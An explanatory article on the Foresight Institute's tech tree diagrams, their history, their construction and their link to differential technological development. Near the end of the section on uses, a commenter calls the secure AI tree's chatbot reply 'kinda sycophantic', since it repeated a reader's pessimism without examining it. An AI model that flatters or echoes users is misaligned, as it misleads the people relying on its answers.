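# Foresight Institute's tech trees and differential technological development

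## What the tech trees are and how the project began

A tech tree is a diagram of technologies in which links show which ones must come before others. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit in San Francisco, has drawn these diagrams since 2022 as part of its Tech Tree project, for fields it wants to advance, including longevity research, nanotechnology and AI security. Each tree starts from a goal, such as mining an asteroid, and shows the capabilities the goal depends on, the problems that block them, and the laboratories and companies working in the area. Foresight intends the trees for newcomers looking for a way into a field and funders looking for work their money could speed up, according to its project page, *Tech Tree*.

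Tech trees take their name and form from strategy games, above all *Civilization*, a series that began in 1991 in which each player leads a people from antiquity to the space age. Players research one technology at a time, and can choose only those whose prerequisites they already have. In the original game, Writing requires the Alphabet, and Literacy requires both Writing and Code of Laws. The tech tree is the chart of all these requirements. A player who wants a distant technology can trace the lines back from it to see what to research now.

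Allison Duettmann, then Foresight's president, wanted tech trees to help newcomers understand a field. Duettmann argued that reports can condense a field but are tedious to read, according to the summary of a 2022 Foresight Institute talk, *Desci Boston 2022 Foresight Tech Trees*. A tech tree is "really just a graphical wikipedia" that shows ideas and the relationships between them. Aaron King, Foresight's research director, made the same comparison in a short Foresight Institute talk, *Tech Tree Project*, and described an ambitious aim of providing a high-level understanding of all the research and companies in each field.

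Christine Peterson founded Foresight in 1986 with Eric Drexler, whom it describes as one of the "founding fathers" of nanotechnology. The organisation runs seminars, workshops, prizes and fellowships for research that it considers too ambitious for established funders. Until 2022 it had three main technical tracks: biotechnology (chiefly extending healthy life), molecular nanotechnology, and "intelligent cooperation", its name for work in cryptography, security and AI that helps people, and eventually AI systems, to cooperate. That year it added neurotechnology and space, according to Foresight Institute's *2022 Progress Report & 2023 Plans* (2022), and these five fields became the subjects of the trees. The core staff grew from three to eight over the same period. Another four researchers formed the core team for the tech trees, and more than ten others contributed regularly, so the project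 was a large commitment for an organisation of this size.

### From conference sessions to diagrams

Foresight's website had carried a similar map before the tech trees. In *Map of Transformational Technologies*, Pat Gratton posted a diagram of technologies and their possible social consequences, and asked readers to point out anything important that was missing. The post is undated, but the joking "dept." line under its headline suggests the early 2000s, when many discussion sites used that format. Foresight does not connect the tech trees to Gratton's map in its later accounts of them.

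Foresight began using the word "tree" in 2021, at first as a heading for conversations. Duettmann opened that year's European meeting, held at a château in Burgundy, with a talk on "Maps & Tech Trees". Six of the sessions in Foresight Institute's *Vision Weekend Europe 2021* had "tree" in their titles: longevity and rejuvenation, biotech, molecular machines, tech tools, computing and AI, and cryptocommerce. Space and neurotechnology shared a session without the word in its title. *The Computing & AI Tree*, for example, was a discussion among four invited speakers.

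In February 2022, Foresight Institute presented a prototype of a longevity tree at ETHDenver, a conference on the Ethereum blockchain. The prototype was still very bare, and Foresight promised to add nodes (the individual items on the map), existing projects and challenges for funders soon. Experts were already building four other trees, for atomically precise manufacturing, brain–computer interfaces, private machine learning and asteroid mining. Foresight hoped to eventually connect the trees so that funders could each plot a preferred path through the combined map.

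### A map to edit and to fund

A map of ageing research was presented at a blockchain conference for funding reasons. Duettmann first planned a single map, much broader than five diagrams, of the technologies that matter for a good long-term future, from health and energy to computing and space. Anyone could edit it, as on Wikipedia, or fund the work, as on Kickstarter. Each field would branch into milestones, and each milestone would show either a project trying to reach it or a request for such a project. Visitors could fund either one.

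Duettmann expected the crowd to get the map very wrong at first and to improve it through continuous correction. Prediction markets, in which people bet on outcomes and the prices serve as forecasts, might help. The funding was also meant to give people a personal stake in how the long-term future turned out, because they would have paid for a step towards it or held a tradeable token in that step.

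At ETHDenver, Foresight described how this might work through a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), whose members use blockchain software to decide together how to spend a common fund. Researchers would submit the challenges holding up progress on their node, and entrepreneurs would respond with project proposals. Domain experts and funders would then vote on what to fund, with votes weighted by reputation. Foresight asked the audience for help with the hard parts, including how to make better projects stand out and how to reward experts for contributing their knowledge. By the time of the Boston talk, Duettmann had added the idea of turning proposals into NFTs (unique blockchain tokens) and dividing them among many owners, who would share in the resulting intellectual property. The summary of that talk also includes the reservation that a bounty system would have few users if it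 depended on cryptocurrency.

The project needed software that a crowd could edit, and a hackathon called MapsMap aimed to produce it. The judges included Duettmann, the investor Balaji Srinivasan and Trent McConaghy of the data company Ocean Protocol. The organisers moved the deadline from 1 March 2022 to 14 March, with awards due on 30 March. They offered $61,000 in all, including $10,000 for an entry that built one feature especially well and $1,000 for constructive criticism. They listed the main prize, for the best prototype, as $30,000 in one place and $50,000 in another, but only the larger figure fits the total.

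Entries had to have open-source code, let anyone change the content, and let users define target outcomes, milestones and dependencies (links showing that one thing is needed before another). The judges would also favour crowdfunding, data exchange with other mapping tools, a phone version, and a simple, playful design modelled on *Civilization*. Another criterion was that several versions of the truth could exist side by side or split off from one another. The organisers did not expect agreement, since one person's solution may look like a problem to someone else.

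They were also unsure whether such maps would be useful, and thought prototypes a good way to find out. The $1,000 prize was for anyone who could explain constructively why the whole idea was mistaken. The competition drew 316 sign-ups and 35 entries, which are now in the gallery of Devpost's *MapsMap*. Two are marked as winners: Constellapedia, an open encyclopedia for mapping problems, and a blockchain service for connecting people who have problems with people who have solutions. In a critique that is not marked as a winner, Wes Chow described difficulties with both the structure of the competition and "the general idea of technology trees". Chow also entered a working tool for building technology subtrees.

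### The five prototypes

By October 2022, Foresight had a public prototype tech tree for each of its five fields. Its report from that month lists mostly outside researchers as the leads.

| Field | Tree | Lead | Lead's organisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biotechnology | Longevity | Aaron King | Foresight Institute |
| Molecular machines | Beneficial nanotech | Yuanning Feng | Northwestern University |
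| Neurotechnology | Beneficial brain–computer interfaces | Maryna Polyakova | Max Planck Institute |
| Intelligent cooperation | Secure computing | Ying Tong Lai | Electric Coin Co |
| Space | Asteroid mining | Romain Fonteyne | European Space Agency |

Seven months after the hackathon, functions for commenting on the trees were still under development, and Foresight described opening the trees to a wide community as a long-term plan. Its work on funding was slightly further along. Foresight had launched a first round of bounties for unsolved challenges and was considering investment syndicates and tokens tied to intellectual property as ways to give a node's funders a stake in it.

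By then, one group of researchers had found a use for a tree. Participants in a 2022 longevity workshop had voted that the most underrated topic in their field was the ageing of the extracellular matrix, the scaffold of proteins around cells. King and two colleagues, Collin Ewald and Brad English, began planning a workshop on it and used the longevity tree as their starting point for defining the area and the work it needed. The result is modest and comes from Foresight's own report to donors, but it is close to what Duettmann had wanted the trees for.

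### Existential hope

The same report's "Beneficial Futures" chapter covers both the tech trees and a second project, Existential Hope. The term comes from the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord. It is the counterpart of existential risk, the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy humanity's long-term prospects. Existential hope is the chance of a change that would make the long-term future much better. Such a change is a "eucatastrophe", which Foresight defines as an event after which the expected value of the world would be much higher.

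Duettmann founded the website ExistentialHope.com well before the tech trees. Moore (2018) introduced it as a new venture to readers of the site Clearer Thinking in August 2018, and counted 24 topic pages of readings and suggestions for action, on subjects from life extension to threats to civilisation. Duettmann's stated aim was to turn people "away from fatalism in the face of doomsday" and give them something to do. By 2022 Foresight had rebuilt the site and added a podcast, in which every guest has to name a eucatastrophe. Morgan Levine, who studies ageing, chose scientific proof that someone had become ten years younger, and Peterson chose the revival of a dog from cryonic storage.

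Foresight presented the tech trees, the Existential Hope platform and *Gaming the Future*, a book about cryptography and cooperation, as three separate efforts at "charting positive trajectories". Its 2023 plans for the trees and Existential Hope shared an idea, however. Foresight planned to add "differential technology nodes" to the trees to show risks and ways to reduce them. For Existential Hope, it planned to bring researchers on existential risk together with laboratory scientists to promote "differential technological progress". Both phrases go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers.

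The tech trees and Existential Hope were most closely linked at a 2023 meetup called "Existential Hope x DeSci Berlin" (DeSci, or decentralised science, is a movement to fund and publish research with blockchain tools). Its main aim, according to Foresight Institute's *2023 Progress Update and Future Plans* (2023), was to explore how the trees could help bring about desirable outcomes when people accelerate ambitious technology. Even there, the trees were called "Foresight Institute's Technology Trees". Foresight's reports, event pages and website otherwise use "Tech Trees" or "Tech Tree project", and never "Existential Hope Tech Tree".

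Foresight Institute's Existential Hope programme maps the future through stories rather than tech trees. Its AI Pathways project, for instance, consists of two detailed scenarios of where AI might lead. The programme is easy to confuse with the tech trees because, in *The Existential Hope Podcast*, Foresight describes it as its "North Star", engaged in "mapping the futures worth aiming for" and the breakthroughs needed to reach them. When the Existential Hope team introduced the programme to newsletter readers, it mentioned a podcast, events and reading lists, but no tech tree.

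### The secure AI tree and the project since

Foresight focused less on the tech trees in 2023. They were a main topic of a two-day workshop on decentralised science in Paris that July, but that autumn's progress report, unlike the previous one, had no section on them. The report opened with a new grant programme for AI safety, Foresight's first of any kind.

In June 2025, Foresight Institute announced its next tree, also about AI, in *New tech tree for secure AI* (2025). The tree maps technical paths towards secure and beneficial AI and has a built-in chatbot to guide visitors. The fuller announcement is titled *Tech tree for secure multipolar AI*, where "multipolar" means a world with many AI systems and no single dominant one. Linda Petrini, an AI researcher and writer, built the tree. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, paid for what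 Foresight called "this final iteration", and Martin Karlsson provided the software, Coordination Network.

The building work appears to be over. "Final iteration" could mean only that there were earlier drafts, but Coordination Network's page for the job, *Foresight Tech Trees cn.v2*, gives its status as "completed". Foresight Institute's undated staff page lists Peterson as interim president and Duettmann as one of the institute's directors. Nobody on that page has the trees in their job title, while Existential Hope has a program director and a communications specialist.

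The trees are still used as reference works. In a later Foresight Institute talk, *It's Time to Harvest the Secure AI Tech Tree*, Andrew Trask of the privacy software nonprofit OpenMined discussed combining the separate solutions on the AI map into one system. In 2026 Foresight still featured that tree prominently on its *Secure AI* page, ahead of its grants and workshops. In *All Resources*, Foresight still describes the trees as a way to show "talent and funders" how they can contribute, which was their original purpose. The description no longer mentions crowdfunding, and funders cannot fund a node through the AI tree itself.

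## How a tree is built and what it shows

Aaron King's longevity tree is the best documented of Foresight's maps, and an early draft illustrates the method. The builder starts from a distant goal, here radical life extension, and asks what would have to exist just before anyone could achieve it. The builder then asks the same question about each answer until the answers are things laboratories can already do.

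One example is cryonic revival, which means reviving a body after storage at very low temperature. *Longevity Tech Tree Prototype v.3* (King, 2021) included nodes for frozen cells, frozen tissue, vitrified organs (cooled into a glass-like state so that ice does not form), a vitrified body and revival itself. These range from routine to speculative. Clinics have frozen and thawed cells for decades, but nobody had revived a whole mammal from such storage by May 2022, when Alex Zhavoronkov, head of the drug company Insilico Medicine, challenged researchers at a Foresight workshop to do so. *2022 Longevity Workshop* (Duettmann and King, 2022) also recorded his interest in using noble gases to cool and warm tissue quickly, which might prevent ice crystals. A tech tree would show ice as a challenge and the gases as a possible solution.

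To find out who was working on what, King also mapped hundreds of research organisations, businesses, funds and government agencies, and spoke with dozens of experts and leaders in the field, according to Foresight Institute's *Aaron King*. Builders also have to weigh how much detail to include and what to emphasise, according to Foresight Institute's *Desci Boston*.

King drew the map at two levels. The first page has more than a hundred short labels in three categories: core technology, longevity technology and general improvement. "General improvement" presumably means benefits beyond longer life, since the page includes long-distance space travel and an end to organ transplant waiting lists. The second page gives an example of zooming in on one node, the microbiome (the microbes that live in and on the body). It lists mechanisms, diagnostics and interventions, such as a change of diet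 or a microbiome transplant, along with nine laboratories, four companies and several professional bodies.

Working backwards is easiest from a clear goal, which ageing research lacked. At the 2022 workshop, Vadim Gladyshev of Harvard asked whether ageing meant a rising death rate, declining fitness, development or accumulated damage. A working group that included King found no consensus on what ageing is or what causes it, and proposed a $20,000 conference to seek one. The answer would change the map, because clearing waste from cells lies directly on the path to the goal if ageing is accumulated damage. Control of gene expression may matter more if ageing is a continuation of the body's development. King's prototype has nodes for both approaches.

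### Why a tech tree is really a graph

In mathematics, a tree is a diagram in which exactly one route connects any two items, so branches never rejoin after they divide. Branches of technology often do rejoin. In *Civilization*, two routes lead from the Alphabet to Literacy, one through Writing and the other through Code of Laws. King's microbiome page has tags for two larger branches, organic replacement and reprogramming. Control of the glymphatic system, which clears waste from the brain, appears twice on the first page, perhaps because it belongs to two branches and King had to draw it in each.

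The accurate term for a map of prerequisites is a directed acyclic graph. "Directed" means that each link runs one way, from a prerequisite to whatever it makes possible. "Acyclic" means that no chain of links leads back to its starting point. If A required B and B required A, nobody could reach either. Without loops, a builder can always list the nodes so that every prerequisite comes before the things that need it, and at least one node will have no prerequisites on the map. Foresight keeps its maps in a graph database, which stores items and the links between them, but such software does not usually rule out loops, so the builder has to.

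A plain link also leaves open whether a prerequisite is essential or only one option among several. At the 2022 workshop, one group argued that unreliable gene therapy was blocking many promising treatments. They wanted a method that would work for about 80% of important uses, and suggested four ways to get one:

- improve the modified viruses that carry genes into cells, for perhaps $100 million
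- build a robot that can safely inject deep organs
- improve delivery in tiny fat particles, for roughly $20 million
- develop a better carrier of some other kind, probably for $100 million

Any one of these four might be enough. In *Civilization*, however, a player needs every prerequisite, so a tree that used the same arrows here would show all four as necessary. A funder who read it that way might pay for all of them instead of choosing the $20 million option.

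### Following one path: measuring autophagy

Foresight Institute offers visitors 11 recommended paths through the trees, called "journey maps". One is about measuring autophagy, the process by which cells digest and recycle their worn-out parts. King's prototype includes the main pieces of this path, and the biology suggests how they fit together.

The path begins with caloric restriction, which people can already practise. A second node covers mTOR and AMPK, two proteins that respond to a cell's supply of nutrients and energy. When food is scarce, mTOR becomes less active and AMPK more active, and autophagy increases. The path then leads to deliberate control of autophagy, followed by the recycling of proteins and organelles (the working parts of a cell) and, eventually, the complete removal of cellular waste.

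The tree has a separate node for "Measure Autophagy in Vivo", meaning in a living body. This is a plausible bottleneck because researchers cannot reliably adjust autophagy without knowing how fast it is running. If a tissue sample contains many of the small sacs that enclose waste for digestion, the cells could be making more sacs or failing to empty them. In a dish, researchers can tell which by blocking digestion with a drug and watching how quickly the sacs build up, but they cannot easily do this in a patient's liver or brain. A good test would also help with several other nodes, because researchers could use it to compare diets, fasting schedules and drugs.

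This path also contains a possible loop. Researchers want a treatment that reliably changes autophagy in people so they can check a new test, but they want a test to find such a treatment. A builder can remove the loop by dividing the nodes more finely. For example, a test that works in mice might come first, then a treatment, then a test for people.

### The five trees of 2022

The other journey maps show some of what the five original trees covered. Longevity had two more, one on fasting according to changes in biomarkers and one on the build-up of advanced glycation end products, compounds that form when sugars react with proteins. The space paths went beyond the asteroid mining in the title of Romain Fonteyne's tree. One was about determining what asteroids are made of, which a miner would need to know before choosing a target. Two others were about terraforming, or making another planet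 habitable, with large mirrors and powerful greenhouse gases made from carbon and fluorine.

Ying Tong Lai's secure computing tree began as a plan for a tree about private machine learning, according to Foresight Institute's *Tech trees to crowd source and crowd fund science*. The two published paths in secure computing were about blockchains. One covered keeping the contents of smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) private, and the other covered using NFTs to support sustainable communities. Maryna Polyakova's tree for brain–computer interfaces, which connect the nervous system to a machine, had no path on the list.

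The three paths in the nanotechnology tree were making chips from materials other than silicon, controlling how nanoparticles assemble, and using "mechanisorption" to store energy or capture carbon. In mechanisorption, molecular pumps force molecules onto a surface and hold them there. Foresight Institute credits the discovery to Liang Feng, one of its fellows, at Northwestern University. Yuanning Feng, who led the nanotechnology tree, was at the same university. Tree builders know the work of nearby colleagues best, and a core team of four researchers covering five fields had limited means of correcting for that, though mechanisorption may well deserve its place.

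Foresight drew all five maps with the same software, a tool for making "civilizational tech trees" that would help direct talent and money to where they could do the most good.

### Inside the secure AI tree

The computing map seems to have gradually become an AI map. A 2024 Foresight workshop on cryptography, security and advanced AI had a session called "The Foresight Intelligent Cooperation Tech Tree", according to Foresight Institute's *AGI* (2024). The secure multipolar AI tree followed in 2025. Petrini was its "lead curator and strategist", according to Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Tech Tree Launch*, and community input also shaped the tree.

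*Foresight Tech Trees cn.v2* lists five goals:

- building a cooperative AI ecosystem, in which AI systems work safely with people and with each other
- privacy-preserving AI collaboration, in which organisations use AI together without revealing their data
- secure and robust AI
- transparent and verifiable AI
- aligned AI agents, which act as people intend

Each goal branches into technical capabilities, shown in black. These lead to orange nodes for the challenges holding them back and green nodes for possible solutions. The tree also identifies the laboratories, companies and projects working on each part.

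Links on this map therefore have several meanings. A capability serves a goal, a challenge blocks a capability, and a solution might remove a challenge. Only the first is a dependency like those in *Civilization*. In its description of the tree, Foresight does not place any capability before another. Such a map can help a reader see what is blocking secure AI, but it is less useful for deciding what order to build the parts in.

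The privacy branch is a good example of how a reader might use the map. Two of its capabilities are secure multi-party computation and federated learning. With secure multi-party computation, several parties can calculate a result from their combined data without showing the data to each other. Suppose three hospitals want to know how many cases of a disease they have in total. A hospital with 12 cases splits its number into three random-looking parts, such as 40, −31 and 3, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The other hospitals do the same. Each then adds up the three parts it holds and announces only that sum. The three sums add up to the correct total, but no hospital has learned another's count. (Practical systems use a form of arithmetic in which the individual parts give nothing away.)

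Federated learning does something similar for training AI. Each hospital keeps its patients' records and trains a copy of a model on them. It sends only the changes in the model to a coordinator, which averages the changes from all the hospitals into a shared model.

Foresight's announcement of the tree does not describe this branch any further, but a well-known weakness of federated learning would fit as the next step. The changes that each hospital sends can reveal details of its records, sometimes enough to reconstruct an image. One possible solution to this challenge is to add up the changes by secure multi-party computation, so that the coordinator receives only the total. The solution to a problem with one capability would then be another capability on the same branch, so here too the structure would be more like a graph than a tree. The organisation at the end of the path could be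 OpenMined, Foresight's example of a group that a visitor might discover on the map.

The one real challenge Foresight gives from the tree is that AI systems that learn alongside each other may become selfish or keep changing their behaviour, and never reach stable cooperation. Game theory has a simple example of each problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so two systems that learn only from their own rewards tend to end up betraying each other, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so learners that keep adjusting to each other's last strategy can cycle through strategies indefinitely. The tree covers both problems with a single orange node, but they probably need different solutions, so a funder would want to know which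 one a project addresses.

The map has a built-in chatbot that can take a newcomer through a branch node by node, describe an organisation's projects to a funder, or suggest papers and laboratories to a researcher interested in a particular challenge.

### Who has used the trees

The May 2022 longevity workshop is the best-documented use of a tree. Foresight Institute's *Join our biotech workshop and technical groups* (2022) advertised it as the "Longevity Tech Trees, Tools, and Prizes Workshop". The workshop opened with an overview of the field based on King's tree. Researchers then gave short talks on unsolved problems, which the organisers placed on the tree. Participants voted for the most important problems, formed groups to propose solutions, and voted again. Winning proposals received $500 each and could then compete for up to $20,000 from the Longevity Prize.

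The extracellular matrix proposal won against eight others. Joe Betts-LaCroix, head of the longevity company Retro Biosciences, had explained in a talk that the matrix breaks up and stiffens with age, and that the body does not repair it in places far from regenerating cells. His group said researchers had no suitable tools to measure or treat the problem. The group asked for $10,000 for a workshop, $10,000 for a research project, a dedicated category in an existing grant programme, and a better matrix node on the longevity tree.

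Duettmann and King do not separate the tree's contribution from that of the talks and votes. Before the workshop, King's 2021 prototype already had nodes for rebuilding the matrix and for its natural turnover. But the group's request for a better node suggests that the existing entry had too little detail to guide much research. At this stage, the experts probably contributed more to the tree than they gained from it. The tree became more useful afterwards, when King and two colleagues used it to plan their follow-up workshop on the matrix.

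Evidence of other uses is scarce. Foresight does not appear to have published visitor numbers, an evaluation, the results of its first bounties, or any example of a grant that a funder made because of a tree. The Future of Life Institute paid for the AI tree, but that shows only that one funder thought the tree worth making.

In the comments under the announcement of the AI tree, a reader who admitted to not having read the tree asked how it would stop someone from building dangerous AI outside the system. The reader argued that fewer chips will be needed as algorithms improve, and that robots might eventually help build hidden factories. Another reader put part of the question to the tree's chatbot, which answered that no current technical or governance scheme could reliably prevent this. It said a determined group could go rogue unless there were surveillance everywhere or global control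 over computing power, models and researchers. Someone replied that the answer was "kinda sycophantic" and that control over just one of the three would be enough. The point about control seems right, at least for computing power, since nobody can train or run a model without it. The chatbot answered directly but repeated the first reader's pessimism without using the map to examine it.

### Keeping the maps current

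The parts of a tree go out of date at different speeds. A goal such as private collaboration can last for decades, but companies close, laboratories change direction and proposed solutions fail. For example, one of the four companies on King's 2021 microbiome page, uBiome, had already filed for bankruptcy in 2019.

King was still working on the longevity tree three years later, and Foresight Institute's *Longevity Tech Tree Update* (2024) records a talk from 5 November 2024. Foresight now lists King as a former research director. The tree depended heavily on King's conversations with experts, so a successor would have to rebuild many of those contacts to maintain it to the same standard.

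An AI tree needs more frequent updates than a longevity tree. Researchers can test a new training method or attack in weeks, while a study of human ageing may take years, so the AI tree's orange and green nodes are likely to go out of date much faster. By December 2026 the AI tree was about 18 months old. A reader could still use it to learn what federated learning is for, but would need to check elsewhere whether a listed challenge was still open or a listed project was still running.

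Foresight may be preparing to replace the 2025 tree. That tree was the second version made with Coordination Network, a small community that builds shared data structures and tools based on language models. The second version is complete, but coordination.network's *Projects* also lists a third version of the Foresight tech trees as "active", with four contributors. The entry has no date or description, so the new version might revise the AI tree or map another field.

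## Using a tree to choose what to speed up and what to delay

A funder can use a tech tree to find the step that is holding up a goal. Nick Bostrom's proposal of differential technological development is to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones. To follow it, the funder also has to know which steps lead to dangerous technologies and whether protections against them will be ready in time.

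*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) argues that if a technology is profitable and needs no rare materials or large factories, someone will probably develop it even if it is banned. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single release of machines that can copy themselves in the wild could kill everyone. People still have some influence over how fast each technology develops, and so perhaps over which comes first.

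The order in which technologies arrive matters even if they all arrive in the end, because a weapon that comes before the defence against it leaves the world exposed until that defence is ready. For biotechnology, Bostrom wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg gives a historical example in *Differential Technology Development*. There is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, and if Europeans had shared them, they could have prevented the pandemics that Europeans brought to the Americas.

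Bostrom's 2002 paper discusses nanotechnology at length and has several links to Foresight. Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first in a list of possible causes of sudden extinction, ranked roughly by probability. He expected a destructive self-copying machine to be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against it. The paper cites Foresight's safety guidelines for nanotechnology when it discusses preventing accidents. The paper began as a talk at a Foresight gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001, and Bostrom suggested in a post on Foresight's website, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, that it might become a Foresight white paper.

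### From one paper to a general principle

Bostrom's views on what to speed up were less settled than the principle. In 2002, he wanted superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to arrive early, partly because it would bring defences against nanotechnology sooner. Michael Nielsen objects in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders.

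Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* treats this technology as a grave danger in its own right. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, lays out the book's arguments for and against slowing it down. The danger is a reason for delay, but starting early could allow more time to prepare. Society may not prepare seriously until a large research effort is under way, and an effort that starts early will take longer to succeed because its tools are more primitive. According to the online reading guide *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom also thought the risk of staying in the present situation was low compared with the risk of the transition to advanced AI, which weakens the case for hurrying.

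Jonas Sandbrink, Sandberg and colleagues restated the principle in 2022, in a form that suits a map. As Sandberg quotes it, the aim is to "leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". A protective technology can interact with a dangerous one in three ways:

- It can make the dangerous technology itself safer, as carbon capture does for a coal plant.
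- It can limit the damage from outside, as a vaccine does.
- It can replace the dangerous technology, as solar power can replace coal.

A substitute may need nothing from the technology it replaces, so it can come first, but a safety device often needs the dangerous technology as a prerequisite. For example, the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons date from the 1960s, long after the first such weapons were built.

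### A worked example

In this invented example, a dangerous technology, D, and the protection against it, P, both require step A, which takes three years. D then requires step B, which takes another two years, while P requires step C, which takes another five. D therefore arrives in year 5 and P in year 8, so the world has the danger without the protection for three years.

| Change | D arrives | P arrives | Gap |
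| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Year 5 | Year 8 | 3 years |
| Speed up A by 1 year | Year 4 | Year 7 | 3 years |
| Speed up C by 2 years | Year 5 | Year 6 | 1 year |
| Delay B by 3 years | Year 8 | Year 8 | None |
| Speed up C by 2 years, which also shortens B by 1 year | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 years |

The gap is (A + C) − (A + B) = C − B, so the shared step, A, cancels out. Speeding up A brings the danger and the protection forward equally, even though A looks like the best thing to fund on an ordinary tech tree because everything depends on it. A may still be worth funding for other benefits.

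The last row shows the effect of knowledge spilling over from one branch to the other. If each year saved on C also saves *s* years on B, then saving *x* years on C leaves a gap of 3 − *x*(1 − *s*) years. In the table *s* is one half, so the spillover cancels half of the reduction in the gap. If *s* were 1, work on the protection would not reduce the gap, and if *s* were greater than 1, the work would widen it. The funder therefore needs estimates of how long each step will take and how much work on one branch speeds up the other, which the links on a tree do not provide.

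The length of the gap is also an imperfect measure of risk. One laboratory might have D in year 5 and hundreds might have it by year 8, so the third year of exposure could be much worse than the first. In that case, cutting the gap from three years to one would remove more than two-thirds of the risk.

Whether money can save two years on C depends on the technology. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan and Apollo projects brought the atomic bomb and the moon landing forward by a decade or more, but each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Solar power is another example. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings would cut it by almost 90%. Sandberg expects money to help most in neglected fields and where researchers can improve an existing technology instead of inventing a new one.

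### What Foresight planned and what it built

Duettmann's hopes for the trees were close to Bostrom's proposal. Duettmann argued that if Foresight joined the separate trees, people could see both risks and protective technologies, and funders could pay for the protective technologies. But the 2022 trees showed only what Foresight called "a desired path through a technology area". Foresight does not appear to have added the "differential technology nodes" it planned for 2023, and its later descriptions of the trees do not mention them.

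The closest equivalents are the orange challenge nodes on the secure AI tree, but these do not show what harm a capability might lead to. On a tree for P in the invented example, an orange node could show what makes C difficult, but D would not appear. A reader could not tell from the tree that funding A also brings D closer.

Foresight makes a differential choice when it decides which trees to draw. A tree for secure AI directs people towards protective work, and it is a reasonable guide for a funder who knows nothing else about the field. Readers can use the trees to find many things to speed up, but nothing to delay. Some of the protective work could also advance AI more broadly. Federated learning, for example, protects hospital records, but it also lets developers train AI on data that they could not otherwise use.

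### Mapping the dangers in advance

Another proposal for a tech tree starts from the dangers of technology, in response to Bostrom's 2019 vulnerable world hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have limited means of preventing crimes, there is little effective global governance, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation if they could.

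Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white or grey, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. His main suggestions for protecting against black balls are much stronger preventive policing and global governance.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković asks why people should wait for a black ball before acting, when they could look into the urn, find the black balls and leave them there. This would mean mapping the real "tech tree", including technologies nobody has built, and examining each branch for risks. Ćirković thinks the map would be valuable even if governments never banned anything on it, because it would help them judge whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

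Ćirković compares the task to repairing a car. A good mechanic can find one faulty part among tens of thousands without knowing every part in detail, though this might seem hopeless to an owner who knows nothing about engines. The mechanic has a mental map of which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail. The same approach should work for technology, since engineers develop it in steps that they can explain, usually by building on something that already exists.

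The analogy has a weakness because nobody has seen a civilisation draw a black ball, while a mechanic has seen many cars of the same kind break down.

Ćirković also considers the objection that technology is too complex to map. If nobody has predicted a technology, its links to existing knowledge are probably weak and indirect. The worst dangers may also arise through effects on society rather than from a single explosion or disease. Advances in neurotechnology, for instance, might distort public discussion far more than deepfakes do. Predicting such effects could remain too resource-intensive for a long time.

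Ćirković replies that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, and Orville Wright said no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković grants that this does not prove the mapping possible, but puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. The examples support the sceptic at least as well. Wright knew as much about aeroplanes as anyone alive and still misjudged what they would soon be able to do, and mistakes like his would make a map unreliable.

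Sandberg gives an example closer to the task of spotting dangers. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors, whose job was to recognise dangerous research, had the finished work but saw no military value in it and allowed its publication. American engineers then used it to develop stealth bombers.

A partial map looks more feasible. Sandberg thinks people can anticipate a danger when it follows from a technology's defining features, or when the technology improves gradually or spreads slowly enough for them to observe its effects. Physicists knew that nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so before anyone built a nuclear weapon, they could expect it to be exceptionally destructive. Cryptographers know that a large quantum computer would break most current encryption, and they are already introducing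 replacements. A tree could usefully show cases like these, although it would be little help with the surprises that worry Bostrom most.

### When protection is also a threat

Even a well-understood technology may not be clearly protective or clearly dangerous. Nielsen gives several examples. A missile shield seems purely defensive, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to attack first. Bostrom has warned against forms of geoengineering that would let individuals alter the climate on their own, while others see geoengineering as protection against climate change. An attacker could even use vaccines to protect one population while releasing a disease in another, although Nielsen still thinks vaccines are clearly protective overall.

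Brain–computer interfaces are also on Nielsen's list, and Foresight has drawn a tree for "beneficial" ones. They might help people keep up with advanced AI, or they might give companies and governments a way to control what people think. Nielsen reports that some well-informed people call them obviously defensive and others call them obviously offensive. Which view is right may depend on who owns the devices, how secure they are and whether the designs are open. A funder would therefore have to assess particular designs, because a single node for the whole technology would be too coarse.

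Nielsen doubts that differential technological development is defined well enough to be a useful category for long-term decisions, and recommends regular reassessment by independent people with different views. A tree could support such reassessment by recording several dated judgements on each node, which would also fit the hackathon organisers' wish for maps that allow disagreement.

### Slowing a technology when others are racing

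In the invented example, only delaying B closed the gap, but the delay works only if everyone who could complete B waits. If two teams are equally fast and one stops, D still arrives in year 5. Bostrom recognised this problem in 2002 and wanted states to be ready, as a last resort, to use force against a country that refused to regulate a technology that could destroy humanity. An error in the tree could then lead to a needless war.

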